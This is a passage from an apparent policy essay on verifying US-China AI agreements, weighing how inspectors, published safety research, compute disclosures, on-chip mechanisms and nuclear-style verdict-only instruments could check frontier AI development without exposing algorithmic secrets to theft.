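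The governments were still far from such an agreement in November 2026. The day after meeting President Xi, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026). China's record of the meeting added few details. That week the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, had warned that AI could threaten human survival, but it did not call for slowing down. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) argues that the United States can have an interest in narrower cooperation on AI safety without trusting China, sharing frontier models or slowing down. Such cooperation would create few new opportunities for theft, but it would not assure either side about the other's pace.

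### Inspectors from a country that wants the secrets

Inspection makes secrets harder to protect even among friendly companies, and the problem is worse when the inspectors may report to whoever is most likely to steal them. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that thorough inspection would be fairly simple, because most AI companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes and keep logs of their experiments. A company could let inspectors read its logs and internal messages, let AI agents search them for violations, and allow inspectors into its offices and data centres.

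This would probably work well for spotting a secret training run, but it would also show an inspector nearly every algorithmic secret the company has. In the illustrative group of four, shared material cancelled the benefit of better security once it added a risk of 4.6% a month. A neutral team with good defences might stay well below that, but inspectors who report to a government that wants the secrets could exceed it in their first week.

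Publishing research would create a similar problem. One option from Lifland and colleagues would require companies to devote perhaps 25% of their computing power to safety research and publish all the code and results, with limited exceptions. Auditors could then check the work without having to judge what counts as safety. But outsiders could also use any published work that made models more capable, so the choice of exceptions would matter a great deal.

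The two sides could ask for less information. Larsen and Dean's disclosures show how much computing power goes to each purpose, which is enough to check a cap on research but reveals little about methods. The auditor still has to see more than it publishes, and each country would want to be sure the auditor was not working for the other.

Some of the checking could be built into chips. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* describes mechanisms that would confirm a chip's location, require a licence before it runs, or prevent its owner from linking it into a large cluster. More advanced versions might verify what a chip is being used for. But China would have reason to suspect hidden functions in chips that American companies design, and the United States would worry about Chinese chips that lack the mechanism.

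Nuclear inspectors have faced this conflict before. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on instruments that could examine secret weapons material and display only whether it passed an agreed test. Similarly, an AI inspector could read a developer's logs on the developer's premises and release only a verdict. Both countries would first have to examine the inspector's software and confirm that nobody had tampered with it. The nuclear instruments worked in demonstrations, but the three parties never put them into regular use.

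*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by Chinese and Western researchers, examines past cooperation for lessons about what the two countries could verify and the limits of doing so. IFP recommends using the existing dialogue between the two governments to prepare verification measures in advance. This could begin with checks that reveal little, such as counting chips and measuring data centres' power use. These checks would not detect a stolen model running on declared chips, so each side would have to rely on its own security against theft until the two agreed on an inspector that could check what the chips were running.
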